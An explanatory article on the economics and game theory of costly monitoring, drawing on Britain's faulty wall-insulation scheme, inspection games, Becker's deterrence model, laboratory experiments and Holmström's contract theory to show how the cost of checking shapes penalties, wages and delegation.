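# Costly monitoring: how the price of checking shapes cooperation and delegation

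## Why checking on others costs something, and why it matters

People who rely on someone else to do a job usually have to make some effort to find out whether it got done. Monitoring, or checking, means spending time, money or other resources to find out what another party did. Economists, game theorists and evolutionary biologists study it, as do, more recently, researchers working on AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions on a user's behalf). The resources a check requires affect how often people check, how they pay those who work for them, and which jobs they would rather do themselves.

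Suppose a homeowner pays a contractor to insulate the outside walls of a house. The contractor covers the insulation boards with render, so the finished wall looks the same whether the contractor sealed the joints or left gaps that let in rain. The homeowner is the *principal*, who delegates the task, and the contractor is the *agent*, who carries it out. The contractor's work behind the render is a *hidden action* because it affects the principal, who cannot see it for free. Economists also call this situation moral hazard.

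Let g be what the contractor gains by cutting corners, F the penalty if the homeowner finds out, c the cost to the homeowner of one check, and q the probability that the homeowner checks. A contractor who cares only about money, and who expects any check to find the fault, cuts corners when g is larger than q times F. If skipping the sealing saves £500 and getting caught costs £5,000, the two are equal when the chance of a check is one in ten. If the parties expect to deal with each other again, the discount factor δ also matters. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, that someone gives to the next round relative to this one. A contractor with δ near 1 cares almost as much about next year's work as about today's saving.

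Something similar happened across Britain in the 2020s, when energy suppliers had to fund insulation, mostly for low-income households. The fullest account is *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Officials estimated from audits of 758 projects that 98% of the homes with external wall insulation, or 22,000 to 23,000 homes, had major faults that needed fixing. The figure for internal wall insulation was 29%. The government did not learn that the problems were widespread until October 2024, even though a new quality-assurance system had been running since July 2021.

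Not all of this was cheating. The officials and industry bodies involved blamed poor skills and confusion over standards as well as businesses cutting corners, and a badly trained installer can leave much the same defects as a dishonest one. The penalty was also weaker in practice than in the contract. Installers are liable for the full cost of repairs, but TrustMark, the private company that runs the quality scheme, saw a risk that some directors would close their firms and open new ones to avoid paying. For a director who can do that, F is small regardless of the contract's terms.

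### Actions, reports and results

A client may want to check an action (did the installer seal the joints?), a report (did the installer insulate all the walls on the invoice?) or a result (is the house dry, and cheaper to heat?). The British scheme had trouble with all three. Some of the work was bad, and the energy regulator Ofgem estimated that businesses had falsified claims for 5,600 to 16,500 homes, potentially worth £56 million to £165 million. The main scheme promised households savings of up to £450 a year, but most of the faults in external insulation were of a kind that spoils its performance, often by letting in water.

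Some of these checks take much more work than others. To look behind the render, someone has to go to the house, perhaps with tools. Checking an invoice means comparing it with other records. The heating bill arrives anyway, so it is tempting to check only that.

A good result does not prove good conduct. A heating bill depends on the weather and the people in the house as well as the insulation, so a mild winter can make a bad job look fine. The bill can also understate the benefit of good work, because people often choose to keep a well-insulated house warmer. And a gap in the render may not rot the wall until years after the installer has been paid.

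Giraudet, Houde and Maher (2018) partly solved this problem in *Moral Hazard and the Energy Efficiency Gap*. They had records of 2,936 home improvements that a utility in Gainesville, Florida, had subsidised, with the date of each job and the household's monthly energy use before and after. They had no direct evidence on quality, so they split the jobs into those that a non-expert can hardly verify, chiefly attic insulation and duct sealing, and those that are easier to judge, such as a new air conditioner. Then they compared the energy savings by day of the week, because they expected workers to be tired or in a hurry on Fridays and to skimp where nobody was likely to notice.

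Savings from the hard-to-verify jobs were significantly lower when the work was done on a Friday, and could disappear entirely, but savings from the easy-to-verify jobs did not drop. Friday jobs were no smaller or cheaper than the rest. There is no obvious reason for the weather or the occupants' habits to vary with the weekday of an installation, so this is fairly good evidence that something went wrong in the work itself. It is less certain that the cause was shirking. As Giraudet and colleagues defined them, the hard-to-verify jobs were also the laborious ones, so fatigue could explain part of the pattern. The result also doesn't show which contractor skimped on which house.

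Their model also accounts for lost sales, which an inspection of finished walls would miss. Contractors who can hide what they do supply the cheapest quality they can get away with. Homeowners expect this, so some who would have paid for good work buy nothing. When the three economists fitted the model to the Florida market, they estimated the total loss from hidden action at about twice the harm from the associated carbon emissions.

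### What a check uses up

Money and staff time are the obvious part of the cost of checking. TrustMark told the National Audit Office that its funding did not let it recruit enough qualified people to audit more projects, and some of its systems for analysing the data were not working until the second half of 2024. A government review found no sign that the responsible ministry had modelled that funding against the number of installations it expected.

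Checking also requires expertise. A homeowner without it could examine a badly insulated wall all afternoon and not notice the problem. The ministry also lacked technical knowledge, and its senior people assumed that the system was working.

An inspector also needs the household to open the door, and officials had to encourage people to accept the audits. The inspector must also know that the job exists. The bodies that certified installers did as many audits as their standard required, but they could not see how many projects had been completed in total. Installers could also game the rules to face fewer audits, so they partly controlled q, which was supposed to discipline them.

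Finding a fault late can make it much more expensive to repair. Repairs to external insulation should normally cost between £5,000 and £18,000 if someone catches the fault before it does major damage. In the most extreme case TrustMark had seen, damp, mould and rot raised the bill above £250,000.

Finally, a check can be wrong. An auditor who fails a sound wall loses the installer money and damages their reputation, and may lead the client to drop a good contractor. A milder problem is a correct finding that nobody can interpret. Until March 2025, auditors in the British scheme had no consistent way to grade their findings. "Non-compliant" could mean anything from missing paperwork to an immediate danger to the household, so nobody could have worked out how many homes were unsafe from the number of failures alone.

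### Agency cost, and the problem of teams

Economists mostly add up these losses as Jensen and Meckling (1976) proposed in *Theory of the Firm*. The paper studies companies whose managers do not own them, and begins with Adam Smith's remark that directors are "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own". It defines *agency cost* as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on assurances (called bonding), and the "residual loss" that remains because the agent still does not act quite as the principal would wish. Monitoring here includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observing the agent.

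In the insulation case, audits are monitoring, the 25-year guarantee that TrustMark requires installers to hold is bonding, and the damp houses are residual loss. These costs are added together because they trade off against each other. A client who never checks saves on audits but ends up with damp houses. A client who checks everything is probably wasting money too, since at some point another £100 of checking prevents less than £100 of harm. The cheapest total will usually leave some bad work undiscovered. The National Audit Office gave the ministry much the same advice when it said to decide what level of fraud and faulty work to expect, justify it, and set the amount of auditing accordingly.

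Four years before Jensen and Meckling, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that firms exist partly because effort is difficult to measure. When two people lift heavy cargo into a truck, anyone can see how much they have loaded by evening, but not how hard each of them lifted. Someone who slacks gets all the benefit of resting but bears only part of the loss, so both are inclined to slack a little. They can't be paid for their individual output, because the work is joint and neither has a separate output. Alchian and Demsetz proposed that one person specialise in watching the others, with the power to renegotiate any member's contract. This person would also keep whatever is left after paying the team, and so would have a reason to watch well. On their account, that person is the owner of the classical capitalist firm.

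Jensen and Meckling sympathised with the attention to monitoring but thought the focus on teams "too narrow and therefore misleading". They argued that a firm has the same problem with its suppliers, customers and creditors, even though it produces nothing jointly with them. The insulation case supports them, since a lone installer working on a single wall can hide bad work. The team argument adds that paying for results can fail even when everybody can see the result, because several people produced it together.

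### The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat

Agency cost is a total, while game theory is used to work out what the two sides will do when each is trying to guess the other's behaviour. Suppose the homeowner always checks, and a check costs less than the fault it would catch. The contractor then does the job properly, and the homeowner keeps paying c to find nothing, so the homeowner stops checking. The contractor notices and starts skimping, which makes checks worth paying for again. No fixed pair of choices is stable in this *inspection game*. A *mixed equilibrium*, in which each side randomises at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options, can be stable, and it is the usual starting point for the theory of random checks. The homeowner could get out of the cycle with *commitment*, the ability to announce a checking policy and be bound by it even when a check is no longer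 worth its cost.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model for cases where both sides can cheat, unlike the inspection game, where only one can. For example, two workshops might swap crates of parts once a month, each packing its crate before seeing the other's. The table gives workshop A's profit first, then workshop B's.

| | B sends good parts | B sends poor parts |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends good parts** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
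| **A sends poor parts** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by sending poor parts whether B sends good parts (5 instead of 3) or poor ones (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both send poor parts and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both sent good parts. The gain from cheating an honest partner, g, is 5 − 3 = 2.

If the workshops will trade again next month, and the month after, they are in a *repeated game* and the sums change. The best-known strategy for it is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and from then on copies the partner's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a workshop that cheats once and then goes back to good parts gains 2 this month and loses 3 the next, when it earns 0 instead of 3. Next month's loss counts only δ as much, so honesty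 pays if 3δ is at least 2, that is, if δ is at least two-thirds. (Cheating every month is less tempting with these numbers, and a δ of one-half is enough to deter it.)

All of this assumes that each workshop knows what the other sent. Suppose A has one false alarm, mistaking a good crate for a poor one. A retaliates the next month, B retaliates the month after, and they keep taking turns cheating each other until another mistake breaks the pattern. Meanwhile, each averages 2.5 instead of 3. Tit-for-tat also guarantees both players the same average payoff when they see each other's moves perfectly, but *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) notes that this guarantee generally fails once there are errors of observation.

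Checking takes work even when the result is correct, because somebody has to open the crate and measure the parts. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, point out that a tit-for-tat player has to check every round, and that most models of repeated games leave out the cost on the assumption that it is small. It probably is small for counting one's change in a shop, but it is larger for checking whether an online payment went through at the right amount, or whether the coffee from a machine has been getting slowly worse. They expect it to be larger still when the other party is software whose workings the user cannot see. In the workshops' case, a tit-for-tat player with an honest partner earns 3 − c a month, while a player who sends good parts and never opens the crate earns the full 3, at least until the partner finds out that nobody is checking.

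## Random inspection and the size of the penalty

A contractor who compares g with qF responds the same way to frequent checks with a small penalty as to rare checks with a large one. Suppose a landlord has 1,000 houses to insulate, skimping saves the contractor £500 a house, and each check costs £200. With a penalty of £5,000, the landlord has to check about one house in ten, which costs £20,000. With a penalty of £50,000, checking one house in a hundred is enough, which costs £2,000.

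*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) bases an economic theory of law enforcement on this trade-off. The theory adds up the harm from offences (net of what offenders gain), the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. If the chance of conviction is halved and the punishment is doubled, offenders who care only about the average outcome commit as many offences as before. The total amount of punishment also stays the same, because half as many people serve sentences twice as long, but spending on police and courts falls. Becker concluded that, for offenders like these, the total is lowest when the chance of conviction is close to zero and the punishment is raised to match.

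In 1965, US public spending on seven major felonies averaged about $500 per reported offence and $2,000 per arrest. Becker thought such costs might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts severely but caught few offenders.

The argument depends on how offenders feel about risk. For a fixed qF, a small chance of ruin deters risk-averse people more than a good chance of a modest fine does. People who enjoy risk are deterred more by the likelier, smaller fine, so the best policy for them keeps the chance of conviction well above zero. Becker cited estimates from US states in which offences usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, and inferred that offenders on balance like risk. Another possible explanation is that offenders give little weight to the distant future (a low δ), and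 so barely distinguish a ten-year sentence from a twenty-year one. Under either explanation, rare checks with huge penalties deter less than the product qF suggests.

### Limits on the penalty

A fine can't take more than the offender has. If a director can walk away from a firm with £2,000 in it, the landlord has to check at least one house in four to deter a £500 saving, whatever penalty the contract names. (An employer can give a poor agent more to lose by paying a wage above the going rate.)

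Mistakes are another reason for restraint. Suppose the auditor wrongly fails one sound wall in twenty. With a £5,000 penalty and a check on one house in ten, an honest contractor loses £25 a house on average. With a £50,000 penalty and a check on one house in a hundred, the average is still £25, but it comes from a 1 in 2,000 chance of a loss that could close the firm. Honest contractors who worry about this will charge more or find other work. Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because good work no longer guarantees escape from the penalty. In a later lecture, Becker wrote that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people. He also mentioned in the original essay that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the sentence is severe, which would undo some of its deterrent effect.

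Penalties must also give someone who cheats a reason not to cheat more. Suppose a contractor gains £500 by skimping on the joints and £3,000 by leaving out the insulation altogether. A contractor who has already decided to cheat will stop at the joints only if the bigger fraud adds at least £2,500 to the expected penalty. The penalty for the bigger fraud must therefore be at least £25,000 higher if the landlord checks one house in ten, and at least £250,000 higher if the landlord checks one in a hundred, which is more than most contractors have to lose. Rare checks therefore make it hard to keep penalties in proportion to offences.

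### When the inspector reacts too

In Becker's model, the authority commits to a fixed probability of conviction. Tsebelis (1989) objected in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* that this treats the police like the weather, a mistake he named the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people go out, but the police have little reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds, so the probability of a check depends on how the people being inspected behave.

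The inspection game makes this precise. Let r be the inspector's reward for detecting a violation. Suppose a fault costs the landlord £2,000 if nobody finds it and £1,000 if a check finds it early, so r is £1,000. The table lists the agent's payoff first, then the inspector's. It leaves out the harm from an undetected violation because that harm doesn't affect whether a check is worthwhile.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
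|---|---|---|
| **Agent violates** | g − F, r − c | g, 0 |
| **Agent complies** | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

Assume that F is larger than g and r is larger than c. Then in each of the four cells one side would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is a mixed one. To find it, work out what makes each side indifferent:

- The agent gets g − qF on average from violating and 0 from complying. These are equal when q = g/F.
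- Let v be the probability of a violation. The inspector gets vr − c on average from checking and 0 from not checking. These are equal when v = c/r.

With the landlord's numbers, the inspection rate is 500/5,000, or 10%, and the violation rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.

The violation rate does not depend on the penalty F. If the landlord doubles the penalty to £10,000, inspections drop to 5% and the contractor still skimps on one house in five. In Tsebelis's account, this could happen because people violate less for a while after the increase, inspectors respond by cutting back, and violations climb to their old level once people notice. Rewards for good behaviour also leave the violation rate unchanged, since they too change only the agent's payoffs. To reduce violations, one has to change the inspector's payoffs, by making checks cheaper or detection more valuable.

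This can be easy to miss in enforcement statistics. The landlord catches bad work in 2% of houses before the increase (10% of 20%) and in 1% afterwards. The higher penalty therefore appears to have halved cheating, but the share of houses with undetected faults has risen from 18% to 19%. The landlord also saves nothing overall, because the cost of checks and the damage they prevent both fall from £20 to £10 per house.

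The ambiguity is worse for an authority that hires an inspector and sees only how many offenders the inspector catches, since a low count can mean either good behaviour or few checks. In the model of *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a higher punishment can even undermine deterrence, because it lowers the maximum level of monitoring the authority can get the inspector to do.

Tsebelis cited as empirical support a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This support is weak because, as Tsebelis noted, the law is likely to become stricter when crime rises, which could hide a real deterrent effect in the data.

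### Who receives the fine

Tsebelis's result also requires that the inspector doesn't keep the fine, but public transport operators often do. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analysed ticket checks in Munich, where the transport association collects a fine from anyone caught without a ticket. In this case, g is the normal fare, F the fine and c the cost of checking one passenger. The inspection rate is again g/F, but the share of passengers who travel without a ticket is c/F, because the fine is also the inspector's reward. A higher fine therefore reduces both checking and cheating.

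In this equilibrium, fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of that cost. Avenhaus thought the figures fitted the formula for the inspection rate fairly well, and blamed the shortfall partly on habitual fare dodgers who recognised the inspectors in time. Passengers may also have been more honest than the model assumes. That would reduce fine revenue too, but it would suit the association, which mainly wants people to buy tickets.

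In an experiment by Tim Friehe and co-authors, expected fines seemed to deter offenders more when the enforcers kept the money, even though the probability of detection, and so the offenders' own financial incentive, was the same. The United States once commonly paid law enforcement agents financial rewards, but it had largely stopped by the late nineteenth century over concerns that the rewards distorted their work.

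Bonuses for compliance cause the opposite problem if the inspector pays them. Suppose the landlord gives the contractor £200 whenever a check finds good work. Checking a good house now costs the landlord £400 in total, so checks are worthwhile only if bad work is more common than before. A bonus B raises the violation rate from c/r to (c + B)/(r + B), here from 20% to 33%. Daniele Nosenzo and three co-authors compared bonuses with fines in a laboratory inspection game in 2014. Fines reduced violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicts.

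### What people do in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the claim about penalties with 196 subjects at the University of Leipzig. They first earned money in a quiz. Half then became thieves who could steal from one another, and half became inspectors. They played 30 periods, in newly drawn groups each time. A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and paid the inspector 10 if it uncovered a theft. The penalty was 6 points in half the periods and 25 in the other half.

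According to the theory, people will steal half the time under both penalties (c/r = 5/10), but inspections will fall from 83% (5/6) under the lower penalty to 20% (5/25) under the higher one. The next table compares these predictions with what the subjects did. Each observed range covers the middle half of the period averages. After 15 periods, the penalty went up in experiment 1 and down in experiment 2.

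| | Thefts predicted | Thefts observed | Inspections predicted | Inspections observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **F = 6, experiment 1** | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| **F = 6, experiment 2** | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| **F = 25, experiment 1** | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| **F = 25, experiment 2** | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less when the penalty was high, as the game predicts. But they cut back far less than predicted, and theft fell as well. Both effects were statistically significant.

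Both sides also earned less than they could have. In experiment 1 under the high penalty, inspectors checked about 36% of the time, so a theft lost the thief 4 points on average (5 − 0.36 × 25). A thief who cared only about money would have stopped, yet people still stole about 40% of the time. At that rate, an inspection cost 5 points and brought in 4 on average, so inspectors would have earned more by checking less.

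Rauhut and Junker attributed this to limited rationality. They simulated players whose decisions combined a calculation from past experience with random noise, and the simulation best matched the observed rates when noise made up about half of the decision. That figure deserves little weight, because heavy noise pulls every rate towards 50% and the observed rates were all within about 20 points of 50%. A dislike of stealing, or pleasure in catching thieves, could also explain why people's rates differed from the predictions.

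Fifteen periods may be too few for behaviour to settle. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, which also reports on 196 subjects and may well use the same data, Rauhut (2009) found that people learn slowly in inspection situations. Tsebelis's claim is about where behaviour eventually settles, so some of the drop in theft could be the temporary drop he expected.

Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, changed the inspectors' reward instead, in an experiment with 200 subjects. In theory, a higher reward should reduce theft and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Theft did fall, but inspections rose. People in these experiments responded to their own incentives as well as their opponents', whereas in equilibrium only the opponents' incentives matter. A higher penalty therefore probably deters some violations but also makes inspection somewhat laxer. Field audits are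 a better guide to the size of the effect outside a laboratory.

### Binding the inspector

In the mixed equilibrium, one house in five has a fault, and damage and checks together cost the landlord an average of £400 a house. Suppose the landlord instead signs an irrevocable contract with a surveyor to check 11% of the houses, chosen by lot. Skimping still gains the contractor £500, but now it costs £550 on average (11% of £5,000), so the contractor does the work properly. The landlord pays £22 a house for checks and nothing for damage.

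The inspection rate has hardly changed, from 10% to 11%, but the landlord no longer needs to find faults to have a reason to check. Commitment also restores Becker's trade-off, because with a penalty of £10,000 the contractor complies even if the surveyor checks only slightly more than 5% of houses. So whether a higher penalty saves money depends largely on whether the inspector can keep checking when the checks never find anything.

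The mixed rates don't hold if the inspector moves first and can't go back on the announced rate, although Tsebelis thought they would hold if the two sides moved in turn. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves that an inspector who prefers compliance then commits to the same rate as before, g/F, and the agent complies. The agent is indifferent at exactly g/F, so in practice the inspector should inspect slightly more often.

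Keeping such a promise is difficult. After a year of clean audits, the £22 looks like waste, and anyone who can cancel the surveyor will want to. Von Stengel suggests randomizing with a roulette wheel or another device whose odds the other side can verify. An inspector who earns money only by catching violators won't want to commit, since full compliance would leave them with the cost of checking and no reward. Paying inspectors out of fines therefore works against this remedy.

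The inspector may also have to commit to tolerating false alarms. Avenhaus considered an inspector who tests whether a state is complying with an arms control treaty it has signed. The inspector can make the test more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms. If the state complies, every alarm is false and hurts both sides, so the inspector would rather not test, which gives the state a reason to cheat. The inspector can solve this problem by always testing and credibly announcing a false-alarm rate just high enough to make cheating unprofitable.

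All this assumes that the agent knows q. Penalties are usually public, but inspection rates often aren't, so people might try to guess the rate from the penalty. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, studied this with 675 participants in groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. This person knew the sanction for getting caught, which was between 100 and 1,900 points, but not the probability of detection. An enforcer had picked that probability from five levels between 25% and 85%, and higher levels cost more.

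When a participant had chosen the sanction, enforcers tended to choose a higher detection probability for higher sanctions, the opposite of what one would expect from Becker's trade-off or the inspection game. When a computer drew the sanction at random, the detection probability was not linked to the sanction. This is not a direct test of the inspection game, because the enforcers earned nothing for catching anyone. Participants also chose the highest sanction in only four groups.

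The potential takers did not notice the pattern. About 34% expected more detection when the sanction was higher, 33% expected less, 20% expected no difference, and the rest had no clear pattern, so on average expected detection did not change with the sanction. Higher sanctions still reduced taking, apparently because the punishment was worse rather than because people thought it more likely. An authority that raises both fines and inspections would therefore do well to announce the inspections separately.

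Announcing the inspection rate can weaken deterrence if people already overestimate it. Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2019), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Sophisticated and Naive Offenders*, modelled a population in which some offenders know the true level of enforcement and others rely on a fixed guess unless the authority reveals it. When enough offenders rely on a guess, the best policy in the model is to enforce little and not reveal the level, so that they keep overestimating it.

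### A few inspections over many periods

Inspectors often have a fixed number of visits to spread over a year. This problem comes from arms control, where the study of inspection games began in the 1960s, according to the survey *Inspection games* by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002). Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation formulated the problem in 1962. An inspector has m inspections for n periods, and the other side wants to commit one violation. It can see and count the visits, so it can safely commit the violation once the inspector has used the last one.

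An inspector makes one visit in two months and comes in the first month with probability q. An agent who violates in the first month expects g − qF, where g is the gain from violating and F is the penalty. An agent who waits can violate safely in the second month if the inspector has already come, which happens with probability q. Otherwise the inspector is certain to come in the second month, so the agent complies and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth qg. The two options are equal when q = g/(F + g), which is one-third if F is twice g. In that case the inspector should wait until the second month two times out of three, because an early visit shows the agent that it can violate safely for the rest of the period.

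With one inspection and more months, every month except the last has the same probability of inspection, and the last month's probability is F/g times as high. If F is ten times g, as in the landlord's case, a single yearly inspection should fall in each month from January to November with probability 1/21 (about 5%) and in December with probability 10/21 (48%). The agent can still expect to gain 11/21 of g, so one visit a year removes slightly less than half of the profit from cheating.

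Von Stengel extended the problem to an agent who wants to violate several times, with a different gain each time. Someone stealing nuclear material, for example, may gain most from the theft that completes a bomb. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation. For m inspections in n periods, the probability of inspecting in the first period is

q = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) · (F/g − 1)^(m − i), summed over i from 0 to m.

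Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. With two inspections in twelve months and F ten times g, q is 20/255, or about 8%. The inspector then applies the formula again with the remaining periods and inspections.

The formula doesn't contain the number of violations so far, so inspectors can use it without knowing what happened in the months they didn't inspect. Von Stengel proved that this number drops out only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it, so that F/g stays constant. He said he had no intuitive explanation for this beyond the algebra.

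Commitment helps here too, but less completely. If the inspector commits to the same random schedule, the agent complies while any inspections remain, and afterwards violates as often as they wanted to. In the two-month example with F twice g, suppose the inspector loses one unit from an undetected violation and half a unit from a detected one. Commitment then cuts the inspector's expected loss from two-thirds of a unit to one-third. The remaining third comes from cases where the inspector visits in the first month and the agent cheats in the second.

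An inspector who doesn't have to make exactly one visit can do better by committing to toss a coin each month and visit on heads. They still make one visit on average, but the chance of a visit is always one-half, and the agent never gains by violating. The difficulty is staffing, since both tosses will land heads a quarter of the time, requiring two visits.

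## Paying an agent whose effort is costly to observe

If an agent can't pay a fine, or the principal can't impose one, the most the agent can lose by cheating is the pay for the job. This makes deterrence more expensive, because the principal can increase the penalty only by offering more pay.

Economists analyse this problem with the hidden-action model, which *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) sets out in its current form. The principal announces a contract that lists a non-negative payment for each possible outcome. The agent then picks the action that leaves them best off after subtracting its cost. The principal sees only the outcome, which depends partly on chance, so the payments can depend on the outcome but not on the action.

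Suppose sealing the joints costs the contractor 1 in effort (e = 1, with all amounts in the same unit). The landlord can't see the joints but can see the heating bill, which falls by the promised amount in 60% of homes with sealed joints and 50% of homes with gaps. If the landlord pays only when the bill falls by that amount, sealing the joints raises the contractor's chance of payment by 10 percentage points, so the payment must be at least 10 to justify the effort. A contractor who seals the joints collects it 60% of the time, so the landlord pays at least 6 on average for work that costs 1.

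A contractor with savings could buy the job from the landlord for 5 and still break even on average. But the contractor would end up 5 ahead or 5 behind, before counting effort, depending largely on the weather. Most people would want extra pay to accept that gamble. Paying for results is therefore expensive whether or not the agent has money, since an agent without money keeps a surplus and an agent with money wants compensation for the risk.

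Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out the best compromise between motivating an agent who dislikes risk and shielding the agent from it. If a principal who doesn't mind risk could see the effort, the agent would get flat pay. If the principal sees only the outcome, pay should rise after outcomes that good work makes more likely and fall after outcomes it makes less likely, with larger adjustments when the outcome is stronger evidence about effort. In one of his examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. An owner who sees only the running time pays more for longer runs and gets half as much effort as an owner who sees the effort.

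### When extra information is worth buying

The landlord could do better with more information than the heating bill. According to Holmström's *informativeness principle*, an extra signal improves the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the outcome already provides. Let x be the outcome, y the extra signal and a the action. The signal is useless exactly when the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

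f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Here the action affects how likely each outcome is, but once the outcome is known, it has no further effect on the signal.

A signal can be useful even if the agent has no control over it. A contractor can't affect the neighbours' heating bills, but those bills help the landlord work out how much of a change in the building's own bill was due to the weather. But some facts that look relevant are useless. If a homeowner's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take, the size of the loss gives the insurer no further information about the precautions. An insurer that doesn't mind risk should then charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest of the loss, however large.

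Holmström showed that even a very noisy signal of the agent's effort helps, although using it makes the agent's pay more random. The principal can give the signal a very small weight, so that the benefit to incentives is proportional to the weight, while the cost of the added risk is proportional to the square of the weight, which is much smaller.

The informativeness principle requires that the principal be free to choose any pay formula. Under a simpler formula, such as a fixed share of output, ignoring an informative signal can be best. Holmström's proof also assumes that a contract that deters slightly lower effort deters much lower effort too. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) replaces his condition with one that covers agents tempted by larger deviations.

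More importantly for monitoring, Holmström's result assumes that the signal is free. He noted that it doesn't show how valuable a signal is, only that the signal can't be worth more than seeing the action itself. *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) points out that a principal who has to pay for precision must quantify the benefit and compare it with the cost.

This is easiest when pay consists of a fixed sum plus a share α of measured output. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the best share as

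α = 1 / (1 + ρkσ²)

where ρ is the agent's aversion to risk, k is how quickly extra effort gets harder, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal, and ρ, k and σ² are all 1. The agent then gets half of the output, and the two sides together gain 1/4, compared with 1/2 if effort were visible. A monitoring system that halves the variance raises the agent's share to two-thirds and the joint gain to 1/3. It is therefore worth buying if it costs less than 1/12.

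### The trade-off between wages and checks

Suppose the landlord ignores the heating bill and pays a fixed wage w. The landlord checks the joints with probability q, at a cost of c per check. If a check catches the contractor shirking, the contractor loses the wage but nothing more. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024) studies a general version of this contract, in which the principal pays to inspect the agent's actions and can base the payment on what the inspection finds.

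A contractor who does the work gets w − e, and one who shirks gets (1 − q)w on average. The contractor therefore works if qw is at least e, so the wage must be at least e/q. This is the same condition as in the previous section, with the saved effort as the gain g and the wage as the penalty F. But Becker's authority could double the penalty at no cost, whereas the landlord has to pay the wage to every contractor who does the job properly.

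The landlord's total cost per job is

e/q + cq

More frequent checks reduce the wage term, e/q, and raise the checking term, cq. Setting the derivative of their sum, −e/q² + c, to zero gives q = √(e/c). The total is then 2√(ec), half for wages and half for checks. This holds if c is at least e. If c is less than e, the landlord checks every job and pays e + c.

| Cost of a check (c), with e = 1 | Probability of a check (q) | Wage | Spending on checks | Total |
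|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 64 | 0.125 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

When a check costs 16, checking every job would cost 17 in total, and random checks save more than half of that. If the cost of a check quadruples, the landlord's total cost under random checks only doubles, because the landlord checks less often and pays the agent more. Paying by the heating bill costs 6 on average, so random checks are cheaper only if each check costs less than 9.

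The landlord won't delegate a task that is worth less than the total. If a check costs 16, that rules out every task worth less than 8, even though the effort costs only 1. When c is at least e, a task worth V is worth delegating only if c is at most V²/(4e). If the effort still costs 1, a check on a task worth 6 can therefore cost no more than 9.

The landlord turns down some tasks that would benefit the two parties overall. If a task is worth 7 and a check costs 16, the joint gain would be 2 after subtracting 1 for effort and an average of 4 for checks. But the contractor would gain 3, from a wage of 4 for effort that costs 1, and the landlord would lose 1 after paying for the wage and the checks.

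Imperfect checks raise the threshold. If a check catches a fraction d of shirkers, the total becomes 2√(ec/d), so a check that misses half of them is equivalent to a perfect check that costs twice as much.

The example also assumes that the landlord can commit to checking in advance. A check costs 16 and could save a wage of only 4, so a landlord who is free to skip it will do so, even if they suspect shirking, unless the check also prevents damage.

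### Efficiency wages

An *efficiency wage* is a wage set above the lowest the worker would accept, so that the worker has something to lose. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz applied the idea to a whole labour market in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984). In their model, firms watch workers only some of the time and dismiss those they catch shirking. Dismissal wouldn't hurt a worker who could immediately get an identical job, so firms pay enough to make the job worth keeping. When all firms do this, wages are too high for everyone to find work, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly. Unemployed people would work for less, but firms won't hire them at a lower wage because they would then have too little reason not to shirk.

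The wage that prevents shirking is higher when checks are rare or new jobs are easy to find, and lower when workers care more about the future. Suppose a worker with a discount factor δ of 0.9 could keep the job indefinitely but, if fired, would never find another that pays more than the cost of effort. The wage must then exceed the cost of effort by e(1 − δ)/(δq) per period. With e = 1 and q = 0.25, that is 0.44, compared with 3 in the one-off job, because a worker caught shirking loses all future premiums, not just one payment.

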